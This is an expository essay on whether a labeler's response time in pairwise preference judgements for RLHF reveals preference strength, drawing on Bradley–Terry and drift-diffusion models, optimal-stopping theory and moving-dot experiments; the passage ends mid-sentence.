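# Does a fast answer mean a strong preference? Response time as evidence in preference labelling

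## What a pairwise judgement records and what it leaves out

Preference labelling is the practice of showing a person, called a labeler, two outputs of an AI system and recording which one they prefer. Developers of language models gather thousands of these comparisons and use them to train their systems to give answers that people like, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually the record of a labeler's judgement contains only the choice, A or B.

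The same software can also log the response time, which is the whole interval from when a pair appears to when the answer is recorded. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) describes these times as essentially free to collect. That paper and *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) each present a training method that assumes a fast answer signals a strong preference.

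Suppose a labeler compares two answers about pasta and clicks "A is better" after two seconds, then compares two answers about tax and clicks "A is better" after twenty. The dataset records the same judgement for both pairs. The labeler may have strongly preferred A in the pasta pair and only slightly preferred it in the tax pair. Or the tax answers may have been longer, or the labeler may not have read the pasta answers at all. How useful the response times are depends on what developers can already learn from the clicks.

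### From clicks to scores

Developers use comparisons to train a reward model, a model that gives each AI output a score. The language model then learns to produce outputs with high scores. The usual bridge between clicks and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a utility *u*, a number for how much the person values it, and makes the chance of a choice depend on the difference:

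P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u(A) − u(B)]))

If the two utilities are equal, the chance of choosing A is 50%. If A's utility is higher by 1, the chance is 73%. It rises to 95% for a difference of 3 and 99.3% for a difference of 5. Adding ten to both utilities doesn't change the chance, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which the labeler chose A, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability above: 0.69 when the scores are level, 0.31 when A leads by 1, and 0.05 when A leads by 3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences and cautions that the result is a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device".

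Preference strength is how much more a person values one option than the other. In the models used here, it is the absolute difference between the two options' utilities, which is also the definition Kaufmann and colleagues use. A click records only the sign of that difference, so its size has to be inferred from other evidence.

### Why the size matters

A developer choosing between two fixed answers only needs to know which one is better. But a language model answers many questions, and a change that improves most answers may ruin a few, so its developer also needs to know how strong each preference is. For example, a health question might have three possible answers: a cautious one that sends the user to a pharmacist, a specific one that is correct, and a specific one that is harmful. A model that always gives specific answers is correct nine times in ten and harmful the rest of the time.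 Two labelers value the outcomes as follows.

| | Labeler 1 | Labeler 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific and correct | 1 | 1 |
| Cautious | 0 | 0 |
| Specific and harmful | −5 | −20 |
| Average value of specific answers | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 |

Both labelers rank the three answers in the same order, so their comparisons are identical if they click without error. But Labeler 1 is better off with the specific model and Labeler 2 with the cautious one. Which model is better for a labeler depends on whether the harmful answer is worth more or less than −9 to them, and this can't be determined from how they rank the answers.

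In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) use this kind of case to prove that no training algorithm given only which answer won can always pick the best available model. In their proof, the Red model gives the better answer to a medical prompt and the Blue model gives the better answer to a poetry prompt. One developer cares mostly about medicine and another mostly about poetry, but they agree on which answers are better. Their datasets are therefore the same, so the algorithm must pick the same model for both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them.

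The theorem assumes that each click reports the ordering correctly. Real clicks are noisy, but the noise helps to measure the strength of a preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the more often people contradict themselves about a pair, the weaker their preference between the two options.

### One click per pair

A developer needs repeated judgements of the same pair to use that measure. If a labeler judged a pair 100 times and chose A 73 times, the utility difference would be about 1. If they chose A 95 times, it would be about 3. But preference datasets typically contain only one comparison per pair, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, and a developer can't work out a frequency from one observation.

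Kaufmann and colleagues describe what happens in training when the only evidence on a pair is one click for A. The penalty keeps shrinking as A's lead grows, so in principle the estimated difference can grow without limit. In practice, a neural network tends to give similar texts similar scores, so many single clicks on similar pairs act a little like repeated clicks on one pair. This keeps the scores finite and gives the model some information about preference strength. How much information it gets depends on the network and the data, which makes this an unreliable basis for the trade-off in the table.

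Strong preferences are the hardest to measure from choices alone. With a utility difference of 5, annotators choose the less preferred option about 67 times in 10,000, and with a difference of 8, about 3 times. Telling the two apart would take thousands of judgements of the same pair. Sawarni and colleagues' main argument for adding response times is that choices contain very little information about the strength of a preference when one option nearly always wins.

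A labeler may also choose differently when shown the same pair again. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one answer written with access to personal memories and one without. Ten of them returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The sample is too small and the material too personal to give a general figure for labeler consistency. But if labelers would change anything close to a third of their choices, it would be useful to know which ones, and a record of the choice alone doesn't show that.

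Whitfill and Slocum raise a further objection that would hold even if labelers judged every pair a thousand times. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling error to the same text with it, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice. In both cases labelers choose the better text nearly 100% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large. On this view, choice frequencies reflect how obvious it is that one answer is better, which can differ from how much better it is.

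### Other sources of strength

Many labelling forms let people mark a preference as slight or clear, and these labels do seem to mean something. In the repeat test just described, people chose the same side again in 74% of the cases they had first marked "much better" and in 59% of those marked "slightly better", though with 46 and 29 judgements behind the two figures, the gap could still be due to chance. To use these labels in training, somebody has to decide how much each one should count. The developers of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, added a hand-set margin to the training formula for each level of stated strength. The team behind HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, multiplied the penalty by 3, 2 or 1. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) objects that there is no principled way to choose such numbers, and no account of how people arrive at the labels.

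Labelers can also rate each answer separately, for example from one to five. The scale makes these ratings hard to interpret, because an answer rated five is not five times as good as an answer rated one, and one labeler's four may be another's three. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) cites earlier work in which comparisons varied less from person to person than ratings did. This lower variation is a large part of why the field prefers comparisons.

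Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 such amounts. The labelers estimated that this made each judgement only 6 to 10% slower. The payments were hypothetical, however, and people may offer more when they don't have to pay.

Developers can also show the same pair to several labellers and treat their agreement as a measure of preference strength. Kaufmann and colleagues did this with a dataset that holds four judgements per pair, which takes four times the labour of collecting one. Agreement is also slightly different from strength, since four people who all mildly prefer A agree perfectly.

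Response time is appealing because it requires no extra question or labeler, and some existing datasets already contain it.

### What the clock measures

Response time is the sum of decision time, when the labeler weighs the two options, and non-decision time, when they perceive the screen, read, and press the key. Only decision time could reflect preference strength, but the log records only the total.

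Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat non-decision time as a constant when people choose between pictures, but that in language tasks it may depend on the text. That time can be long. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), labelers judged 60 pairs of stories, each story roughly 500 words long. At 250 words a minute, reading one pair takes about four minutes. A labeler who reads 10% faster saves about 22 seconds from reading speed alone, which is more than the whole gap between the pasta and tax answers. One labeler in that study worked so quickly that the researchers felt they had to justify keeping the data, because very fast answers normally raise suspicion of inattention.

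The split between reading and judging is also less clean for text than the definitions suggest, because people weigh the answers while they read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* supplements preference labels with a record of how labelers moved through the prompt and the two answers. In one comparison, about flavourings for beef patties, the labeler's estimated gaze concentrated on a strange remark about mayonnaise as a weapon. That pause was partly reading and partly judging, and timing it can't separate the two. A labeler who meets an absurd sentence early on may decide before reaching the second answer.

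### Three claims inside "fast means strong"

People who say that fast answers signal strong preferences may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The most modest claim is one of association, that a person answers faster on average when the utility difference between the options is larger. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, call this relation the chronometric function and describe it as the counterpart of the psychometric function, the finding that people choose more consistently when the options are further apart. The drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary, predicts both. To test the claim, a researcher needs a measure of preference strength that is independent of response time. The researcher can set the strength experimentally or estimate it from the same person's other choices.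 *Response time and utility* (2017) works out what pattern choices and response times must show together if time is a monotone function of unobserved utility differences.

Even a solid association between response time and preference strength could be useless in practice if the clicks already determine the utilities. The added-information claim is that response time reveals something about preferences that the choices do not. The natural test is to predict choices the model has not seen, once with the times and once without. Repeating this with the times shuffled among the pairs checks whether any gain comes from the training method rather than the times. Another test is to present the same problem again. In *Revealed strength of preference*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) found that people were more likely to reverse choices they had first made slowly, something a single click cannot reveal.

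There is also a theoretical argument that response times add information to choices. Suppose someone's valuations fluctuate, so that A is worth 1 more to them than B on 60% of occasions, and B is worth 3 more on the other 40%. They choose A more often, but on average they value B more, by 0.6. An analyst who saw only the choices would wrongly conclude that they prefer A. But if larger differences produce faster answers, their choices of B will tend to be faster than their choices of A. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if, within every time limit, the person chooses A at least as many times as B, they must value A at least as highly on average, whatever the shape of the noise. The proof assumes that larger differences produce faster answers, and applying it requires many answers to the same pair, which labelling projects rarely have.

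The strongest claim, the measurement claim, is that response times give preference strengths on a scale that people can compare across items or labelers. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) shows how much an analyst must know to measure preferences this way. From choices alone, an analyst can learn only how often the hidden utility difference falls on each side of zero. With response times as well, an analyst who knows the exact curve linking difference to time can recover the entire distribution of differences. An analyst who knows only that the curve slopes downwards can recover only the properties that stay the same however the scale is stretched. Suppose that time in seconds equals 10 divided by the utility difference. Then the pasta preference has strength 5 and the tax preference 0.5, a ratio of ten. If time equals 10 divided by the square of the difference, the ratio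 is about three. The pasta preference is stronger under both curves, but the two response times are not enough to determine which curve is right.

Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, found the same difficulty in happiness surveys, where the conclusions depend on assumptions about the hidden scale underlying people's answers. They confirmed in an online survey that response times carry information about that scale, and used the times to test the assumptions. Among the methods for training reward models, ResponseRank uses only the order of response times within groups of similar comparisons, while Sawarni and colleagues use average times in seconds and an explicit formula.

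Using response times to compare the strength of different people's preferences requires still more evidence. Konovalov and Krajbich describe Anne and Bob, who both turn down $25 today for $40 in two weeks, Anne after five seconds and Bob after ten. They argue that Anne is probably more patient, but add that the inference could fail if she relies on a rule of thumb while he deliberates, or if she is simply younger. Response times need to be checked against an independent measure of preference strength, across different people and different material. The material matters because a labeler can spot a misspelt word in two seconds but need twenty to notice that a drug dose is ten times too high. Treating those times as measures of preference strength would rank the spelling mistake above the overdose.

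## Why theory expects strong preferences to produce fast answers

The drift-diffusion model is the main theoretical reason to expect strong preferences to produce fast answers. Psychologists developed it for perceptual tasks, in which people identify an image or a sound, and economists later applied it to choices between goods.

### From evidence to an answer

Suppose a labeller is comparing answers A and B. A single number, the evidence, describes which way they are leaning. It starts at zero, rises when they notice something in A's favour and falls when they notice something in B's favour. They choose A if the evidence reaches an upper boundary, *a*, and B if it reaches a lower boundary, −*a*. The decision time is how long the evidence takes to reach a boundary.

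The evidence after time *t* is

E(t) = r·t + W(t)

where *r* is the drift and W(t) is random noise with an average of zero and a variance of *t*. The drift equals the utility difference between A and B, so it is positive if the labeler values A more. When the drift is large, the evidence heads almost straight for a boundary. When it is small, the evidence wanders.

A version with separate steps shows where the model's formulas come from. In this version, the evidence moves up or down by 0.1 every hundredth of a unit of time. Both directions are equally likely if *r* is 0, and 55% of steps go up on average if *r* is 1. With boundaries at +1 and −1, the labeler answers once there have been ten more steps one way than the other.

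Now take any path that ends at +1 and swap every step up for a step down. The mirrored path ends at −1. The original has ten more steps up than down, so it is (0.55/0.45)^10, or about 7.4, times as likely as its mirror image. This is true of every path and its mirror image, so the labeler chooses A about 7.4 times as often as B, which is 88% of the time. As the steps get smaller, the ratio approaches exp(2ar), which gives

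P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ar))

The average decision time comes from a similar argument. The evidence rises by *r* per unit of time on average, so its average value at the moment of decision is *r* times the average decision time. But at that moment the evidence is always either +*a* or −*a*. If we code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average final evidence is also *a* times the average choice. Therefore

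a · E[choice] = r · E[decision time]

where E[ ] means the average over many repetitions. The average choice is the probability of A minus the probability of B, which works out as tanh(ar), an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The average decision time is therefore a·tanh(ar)/r, or *a*² when the drift is zero. Rearranging the same equation gives

r/a = E[choice] / E[decision time]

The preference is strong if the labeler chooses consistently and quickly. Sawarni and colleagues build their training method on this ratio, as do Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*. The ratio gives the drift only relative to the boundary, so a more cautious labeler, who has a higher boundary, appears to have weaker preferences.

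The formula for the choice probability is the Bradley–Terry model with a utility difference of 2*ar*, so a developer who keeps the choices and discards the times is using the same model that reward training already uses. The factor of 2*a* only changes the units. For example, when *a* is 1, a drift of 0.5 corresponds to a Bradley–Terry difference of 1, and both give a 73% chance of choosing A.

### Where the times add most

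With the boundary at 1, the formulas give these values:

| Drift | Probability of choosing A | Mean decision time | Standard deviation of decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.924 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.762 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.482 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.250 | 0.12 |

When the drift doubles from 2 to 4, the probability of choosing A barely changes, because it was already close to 1, but the mean decision time falls by almost half. At the weak end of the table, between drifts of 0 and 0.5, the choice probability rises by 23 percentage points while the mean time falls by only 8%.

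This matters for strong preferences, which choices measure badly. Distinguishing a Bradley–Terry difference of 5 from one of 8 takes thousands of choices. These differences correspond to drifts of 2.5 and 4, with mean decision times of 0.39 and 0.25. If the model is right, with about 30 timed answers to each pair, the average times would differ by nearly three standard errors.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) works out how much one answer contributes to an estimate of the drift. For choices alone, the contribution is *a*² times the variance of the choice, where *a* is the boundary. For choices and times together, it is the mean decision time. With the boundary at 1, these are 0.79 and 0.92 for a drift of 0.5, so the times add little. For a drift of 4 they are 0.0013 and 0.25, so an answer with its time is worth nearly 190 answers without times. The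 paper's own guarantee is weaker than this comparison suggests, because it applies the shortest mean decision time in the dataset to every pair. Sawarni and colleagues replace that minimum with an average over pairs. They show that as reward differences grow, the estimate's error grows exponentially with choices alone but only polynomially when times are also used.

All of this assumes that the developer can observe decision time itself. The table's unit of time is arbitrary, but if it is ten seconds, the decision times for drifts of 2 and 4 differ by 2.3 seconds, a gap that differences in reading time can easily hide. Using times helps most when decision times are shortest.

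### How little one answer reveals

Even if response times included no reading time, a single one would be weak evidence of how strong a preference is. The standard deviations in the table follow from the formula for the full distribution of decision times in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026). At a drift of 1, the mean decision time is 0.76 and the standard deviation is 0.58. At a drift of 2, the mean is 0.48 and the standard deviation is 0.32, so the two distributions overlap heavily.

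Suppose a developer knows that the drift on a pair is either 1 or 2, and sees one answer after a decision time of *t*. The same formula implies that this time is 2.44·exp(−1.5t) times as likely if the drift is 2 as if it is 1. Even a decision time of zero would favour the stronger preference by only 2.44 to 1, and a time of 0.5 units favours it by only 1.15 to 1. But a time of 2 units favours the weaker preference by about 8 to 1. A very slow answer is therefore much stronger evidence of a weak preference than a very fast answer is of a strong one. A click on A is even weaker evidence here, since it is only 1.11 times as likely at the higher drift.

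Averaging over 25 answers to each pair reduces the standard errors of the two means to 0.12 and 0.06, compared with a gap of 0.28 between the means. If each pair has just one answer, a reward model can average only across similar pairs.

Less intuitively, the model also predicts that, for any one pair, choices of the worse option take as long on average as choices of the better one, because mirroring an evidence path changes the answer from A to B but leaves the path's length the same. In many experiments, however, slower answers are more often wrong, meaning that the person chose the item they had rated lower beforehand. This mismatch led economists to ask what a sensible person would do when faced with the same choice.

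### Why anyone would decide this way

People take longest to choose between options that are almost equally good, which seems wasteful because choosing the wrong one makes almost no difference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues mention the extreme case of Buridan's ass, which takes forever to decide between two identical options. Their explanation is that people can't see in advance that the options are close, and finding out that you are indifferent takes longer than recognising a clear preference.

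Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, make this argument precise. In their model, a person doesn't know the utilities of two options but receives noisy signals about both. Each moment of thinking reduces the person's payoff by the same amount. The person chooses when to stop to maximize the expected utility of the chosen option minus the total reduction for time spent.

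The best stopping rule depends on what the person believes at the start. Suppose they know that one option is better by exactly 2 but don't know which. If the evidence is back at zero after a minute, they are where they began, because they are still sure that the options differ by 2. The best rule is therefore to use the same boundary throughout, as the standard drift-diffusion model assumes. This result goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s.

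Usually, though, people don't know the size of the difference either. If the evidence still barely favors either option after a minute, the options are probably about equally good, and there is little to gain from thinking further. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that when the size of the difference is unknown, the person should require less and less evidence as time passes, with the required amount eventually shrinking in proportion to 1/t. Slower answers therefore rest on weaker evidence. Across many decisions, they are also less accurate, provided the person's initial beliefs about how utilities vary are correct.

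The more useful result for interpreting a log of response times is about inferring preference strength from time. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if the drifts across a set of pairs are normally distributed around zero, a longer response time makes it more likely that the drift was smaller than any given size. The proof requires that b(t)/√(1+t) never increase, where b(t) is the boundary and the noise and the spread of drifts are both set to one. Constant and shrinking boundaries satisfy this condition, as does the optimal boundary in their model.

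The same theory also implies that response times depend on more than the strength of a preference. Fudenberg and colleagues compare a choice between two houses with a choice between two lunches, where the utility difference is the same. They expect people to spend longer on the houses, because houses generally differ more and a large difference is worth looking for. In labelling, equally strong preferences about medical advice and about birthday poems could therefore produce different times, even when the same careful person labels both.

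The theory also assumes that the cost of thinking stays constant. Fudenberg and colleagues show that if there is no restriction on how this cost changes over time, almost any pattern of choices and response times is consistent with optimal stopping. The cost isn't constant for a labeler who gets bored or who knows that the form closes after three minutes. So knowing that someone stops optimally tells us little about their response times unless we also know something about their costs and beliefs.

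### Results that need no diffusion model

Some conclusions require only that decision time falls as the utility difference grows, whatever the shape of the curve. This assumption can be tested against data. If a labeler values A above B and B above C, the difference between A and C is the sum of the other two differences, so they must choose between A and C faster than they choose within either of the other pairs. Differences also add up across separate sets of options. If the labeler chooses A over B faster than D over E, and B over C faster than E over F, they must choose A over C faster than D over F.

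Echenique and Saito's *Response time and utility* provides a test for such patterns. Echenique and colleagues describe it as non-statistical, meaning it doesn't allow for random variation. If each pair had only one recorded answer, a labeler who fits the assumption perfectly would still break such rules often, because the standard deviations in the table are so large.

In Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' model, the utility difference between two options varies randomly from one occasion to the next, and the underlying preference is the average difference. A decision takes very long when the difference on that occasion is close to zero, and less time as the difference grows in either direction.

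To reveal a preference for A, their first theorem requires A to be level or ahead within every time limit. If *p* is the share of choices that go to A, and F_A(t) and F_B(t) are the shares of the A choices and B choices that the labeler has made by time *t*, this means that, for every *t*,

p · F_A(t) ≥ (1 − p) · F_B(t)

Suppose a labeler judges a pair 100 times and chooses A 60 times. 25 of the A choices and 10 of the B choices take five seconds or less, 45 and 25 take ten seconds or less, and B choices don't outnumber A choices at any other cutoff. Each B choice can then be paired with an A choice that was at least as fast, and so showed at least as large an advantage. The average advantage therefore can't favour B. If B had been ahead 20 to 10 at five seconds, the theorem wouldn't show which option the average favours, because a few very large advantages for B might outweigh many small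 ones for A.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues illustrate the value of this caution with a choice between $1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of $20. In their example, a person's attitude to risk varies, and they take the certain dollar 60% of the time. An analyst who assumes symmetric fluctuations would wrongly conclude that the person prefers the dollar. The utility difference ranges from 0.83 in favour of the dollar to 2.31 in favour of the gamble, and on average it favours the gamble by about 0.05. If decision time is 1 divided by the size of the difference, every answer faster than 1.2 units is a choice of the gamble. The condition therefore fails in both directions, and an analyst who applies it avoids the wrong conclusion by drawing none.

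This theorem identifies which option is better, but not by how much. To compare the strength of preferences, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also assume that the fluctuations are symmetric around their average. Suppose a labeler compares a reference answer Z with X 100 times and with Y 100 times. Z wins 80 times against X and 60 times against Y. Because Z lost to X 20 times, the analyst looks up Z's 20th fastest win over X. Z lost to Y 40 times, so the analyst looks up its 40th fastest win over Y. If those wins took 4 seconds and 12 seconds, the shorter time for X means that Z's lead over X is larger than its lead over Y. The analyst can therefore infer that the labeler prefers Y to X, even though the labeler never compared them directly.

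The method works because, with symmetric fluctuations, differences of more than twice the average and differences below zero are equally common. Z lost to X 20 times, so in about 20 of its wins the difference was more than twice the average. Those are the 20 fastest wins, and the slowest of them shows how long an answer takes when the difference is twice the average. A shorter time means a stronger preference.

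Alós-Ferrer and colleagues stress that the mean or median time can't replace this calculation. Suppose the decision time in seconds is 10 divided by the size of the utility difference. In one pair, A is always worth 1 more than B, so every answer takes ten seconds. In another pair, C is worth 3 more than D on 40% of occasions, 0.5 more on 20%, and 2 less on the remaining 40%. C's average lead is 0.5, half of A's, but the answers take 7.3 seconds on average because the labeler usually has a strong preference, even though its direction changes.

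If we also assume that the fluctuations have the same shape for every pair, we can use response times to predict how often the labeler would choose X over Y. Suppose the labeler compares Z with X 100 times, and the 50th fastest choice of Z takes 7 seconds. That time corresponds to Z's average lead over X, because the lead is larger than its average on half of the occasions. If the labeler chooses Z over Y within 7 seconds on 27 of 100 occasions, they should choose X over Y 27% of the time. A later experiment could check this prediction directly.

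Real data should meet these conditions fairly often. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that standard models from economics and psychology, including drift-diffusion models with constant or shrinking boundaries, always produce data that satisfy the first theorem's condition. But a dataset with one click per pair has no 20th fastest win, so it can't support the percentile method or the prediction.

### The assumption behind the theorems

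These theorems assume rather than prove that people answer faster when their preferences are stronger. Benkert and colleagues, whose framework covers several of these results as special cases, call this their central assumption and cite experiments to support it.

The assumption that stronger preferences produce faster answers is harder to test than it looks. Suppose an analyst has thousands of one labeler's answers to a single pair. The analyst can pick any decreasing curve and use it to convert each response time into a utility difference. The result is always a possible distribution of differences, so no pattern of times can disprove the assumption. Without an independent measure of preference strength, a researcher can test it only on several pairs whose utility differences must add up.

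If the assumption is false, the theorems can give the wrong answer. Consider again the person who usually values A more by 1 but sometimes values B more by 3, and who values B more on average. Suppose they double-check whenever a lot seems to be at stake, so that larger differences take longer. They then choose A quickly and B slowly. Within every time limit they choose A more often than B, so the first theorem wrongly implies that they prefer A.

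The drift-diffusion model predicts that stronger preferences produce faster answers, but this prediction relies on two assumptions. The drift must equal the utility difference and the boundary must be the same for every pair, and either assumption can be wrong.

The drift is the rate at which evidence builds up, and it depends on how easy the difference is to see as well as how much it matters. Fudenberg and colleagues discuss earlier models in which the drift is the utility difference multiplied by a separate signal strength. In the earlier example of the drug dose and the misspelt word, suppose the utility difference is 4 for the dose, with a signal strength of 0.25, and 1 for the spelling, with a signal strength of 2. The drift is then 1 for the dose and 2 for the spelling. The mean decision times are 0.76 and 0.48, and the labeler picks the better option in 88% of the dose pairs and 98%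 of the spelling pairs. Both the times and the choices make the spelling preference look stronger, although the labeler cares more about the dose. Adding response times can't correct this error, because times and choices both depend on the drift.

### When hard choices get fast answers

The boundary may also change from pair to pair. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (Gonçalves, 2024) studies a person who can tell at the start how hard a decision will be. As in the optimal-stopping model, each moment of thinking carries a penalty, and the person decides how certain to be before answering. The paper measures difficulty by the ratio of drift to noise, and a low ratio means a hard problem.

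In Gonçalves's model, a higher drift makes evidence build up faster, which shortens the decision. But it also makes each second of thinking more productive, so it is worth thinking longer to be more certain, which lengthens the decision. Gonçalves proves that accuracy always rises with the drift, while the average decision time first rises and then falls. So in the model, people answer quickly both when the problem is easy and when it is so hard that thinking about it isn't worth the effort.

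His equations give a simple rule when both options are equally likely to be the better one. Let *S* be the number of seconds of thinking that cost the person as much as choosing the worse option would. With unit noise and drift *r*, they should stop when the log-odds of being right reach the value *L* that solves

S · r² = sinh(L) + L

where sinh(L) is (exp(L) − exp(−L))/2. The mean decision time is then L·tanh(L/2)/(2r²). The following table applies this rule to two labelers. The first cares enough about being right that a mistake is as bad as 100 seconds of thinking. For the second, a mistake is only as bad as 10 seconds.

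| Drift | Right answers, S = 100 | Mean time, S = 100 | Right answers, S = 10 | Mean time, S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 53% | 1.6 s | 50% | 0.02 s |
| 0.1 | 62% | 5.9 s | 51% | 0.06 s |
| 0.2 | 83% | 13.4 s | 55% | 0.25 s |
| 0.4 | 96% | 9.4 s | 68% | 0.87 s |
| 1 | 99.5% | 2.6 s | 94% | 1.2 s |

When the first labeler answers after about two seconds, the choice could have been obvious or they could have had almost no idea. The second labeler answers the hardest pairs fastest, and their average time rises with the drift until the drift reaches about 0.7. A developer who read this person's fast answers as strong preferences would give the most weight to nearly random choices.

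Paying labelers by the pair could push them towards the right-hand columns, because they earn less if they think for longer and may lose nothing for wrong answers. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, people likewise decide earlier when thinking costs more, and they are no more accurate.

Gonçalves notes that his result also holds when the drift is proportional to the difference in payoffs, as in the usual application of the drift-diffusion model to preferences. He also proves that, in a much broader class of models that need not involve diffusion, response time can't always rise or always fall as decisions get harder. In these models, people give up some payoff to get information and take longer when they get more of it.

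This prediction depends on whether people recognise the difficulty before they start. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model they can't, because a person learns how close the options are only by thinking about them. Gonçalves (2026), in a revision of the same paper, states that harder problems take longer under a fixed stopping rule, but that this relation no longer holds when people see the difficulty beforehand and adjust. Both situations seem likely in labelling. Two short replies about pasta may look easy to compare until the labeller tries. A labeller can see at once that two pages of dense tax law will be hard and, if tired, may pick a reply after the first paragraph.

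The same reasoning applies to differences in ability. In Gonçalves's model, more able people are faster on easy problems and slower on very hard ones, because on very hard problems the effort is worthwhile only for them. His example is students who hand in an exam early, either because they have finished or because they are stuck. Instead of timing people, he suggests offering a tiny bonus for choosing one of the options and measuring how far choices shift. Harder problems produce larger shifts, even when people give up on them.

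If a labeler stops at a moment unrelated to the evidence, such as when a timer runs out, the decision time contains no information about the strength of the preference. Accuracy then rises with time instead of falling. With a drift of 1, someone who stops after 0.25 units has a 69% chance of choosing the better option, and someone who stops after 1 unit has an 84% chance. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, an earlier version of their paper, cite experiments in which slower answers were less accurate under normal conditions but more accurate when the experimenters rewarded speed. They suggest that people under time pressure may be stopping at random.

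A labeler can also be fast because they were leaning one way before they started. Psychologists added random starting points to the drift-diffusion model because people's errors on difficult tasks are often faster than their correct answers. Suppose a labeler tends to favour longer answers, so their evidence starts at 0.8 when A is longer, and they choose A if it reaches 1. Even with no preference between the two texts, and so zero drift, they choose A 90% of the time, and their answers take 0.36 units of time on average. An unbiased labeler with a drift of 2 takes longer, averaging 0.48 units.

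## Toy experiments in which the experimenter sets the strength

Ordinary preference data can't settle whether fast choices mean strong preferences, because nobody knows how strong the preferences were. An analyst has to estimate their strength from the choices, and anything that affects the choices may also affect the response times. If two answers about pensions are so badly written that labelers struggle to see how they differ, the labelers will choose slowly and inconsistently, however much the difference matters to them. The analyst will mistake the inconsistency for a weak preference and count the pair as evidence that weak preferences slow people down, even if preference strength had no effect on time.

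Asking people to rate the options beforehand only partly solves this. Shevlin, Smith and colleagues (2022) point out in *High-value decisions are fast and accurate, inconsistent with diminishing value sensitivity* that ratings are a noisy record of what people value, and may be noisier on some parts of the scale than others.

In a toy experiment, the researcher sets the strength of each preference. Economists often do this by paying people a known amount for each option, a method called induced values. Duffy and Smith (2023), in *Stochastic choice and imperfect judgments of line lengths*, favour it because researchers running standard choice experiments know people's preferences imperfectly or not at all. The researcher knows the difference in value between two options before anyone chooses, so bad writing or a tired participant can't change the estimate of it.

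### Moving dots

The simplest experiments of this kind involve no preferences. Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy of a perceptual decision*, showed people a patch of moving dots and asked whether it was drifting left or right. A set percentage of the dots moved together while the rest jumped about at random. This percentage was the strength of the evidence. People watched for as long as they needed, answered by looking at a target on one side, and then heard a tone that indicated whether they were right.

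Six observers, two of them authors of the paper, made about 100 judgements at each of six strengths. All six answered faster as the motion grew stronger. Palmer and colleagues fitted the drift-diffusion formulas from the previous section, with the drift proportional to the motion strength and a constant added for non-decision time. The averages of the six observers' fitted parameters give this curve:

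| Dots moving together | Right answers | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.85 s |
| 3.2% | 72% | 0.82 s |
| 6.4% | 87% | 0.74 s |
| 12.8% | 98% | 0.60 s |
| 25.6% | over 99.9% | 0.48 s |
| 51.2% | over 99.9% | 0.41 s |

The curve is flat at the weak end, steepest in the middle and flat again once non-decision time, about 0.35 seconds, makes up most of the total. Between 12.8% and 51.2%, accuracy has almost no room to improve, but the time still falls by 0.19 seconds. In a further experiment focused on this range, two observers made 200 judgements at each of five strengths from 10% to 100%. Their accuracy was at or near 100% at most of these strengths, but their times kept falling. This pattern makes response times attractive for measuring strong preferences.

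The formulas also predict that the motion strength at which response time has fallen halfway should be about 3.5 times the strength at which accuracy has risen halfway. The observers' average ratio was 3.4. A rival model, in which people wait for one decisive moment instead of adding up evidence, predicts a ratio of 1. Sawarni and colleagues take their formulas for choices and times from this paper, so part of the case for timing labelers depends on these results with moving dots.

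The one known flaw in the fit is that wrong answers took 847 milliseconds on average and right ones 769, although the model predicts equal times. With six observers, this difference could be due to chance, though monkeys doing the same task showed a similar and more reliable one. The difference is small compared with the effect of motion strength.

The fitted curves also show that response times compare poorly between people. One observer needed about 0.80 seconds when 12.8% of the dots moved together, and was right 86% of the time on that display. Another needed only 0.69 seconds when the dots had no common direction. Ranking the two displays by speed would wrongly suggest that the second had the stronger motion. The observers differed this much even though they were practised and most had been given a target. Palmer and colleagues had asked them to aim for about 0.8 seconds on the hardest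 displays because people in pilot tests had worked at such different speeds.

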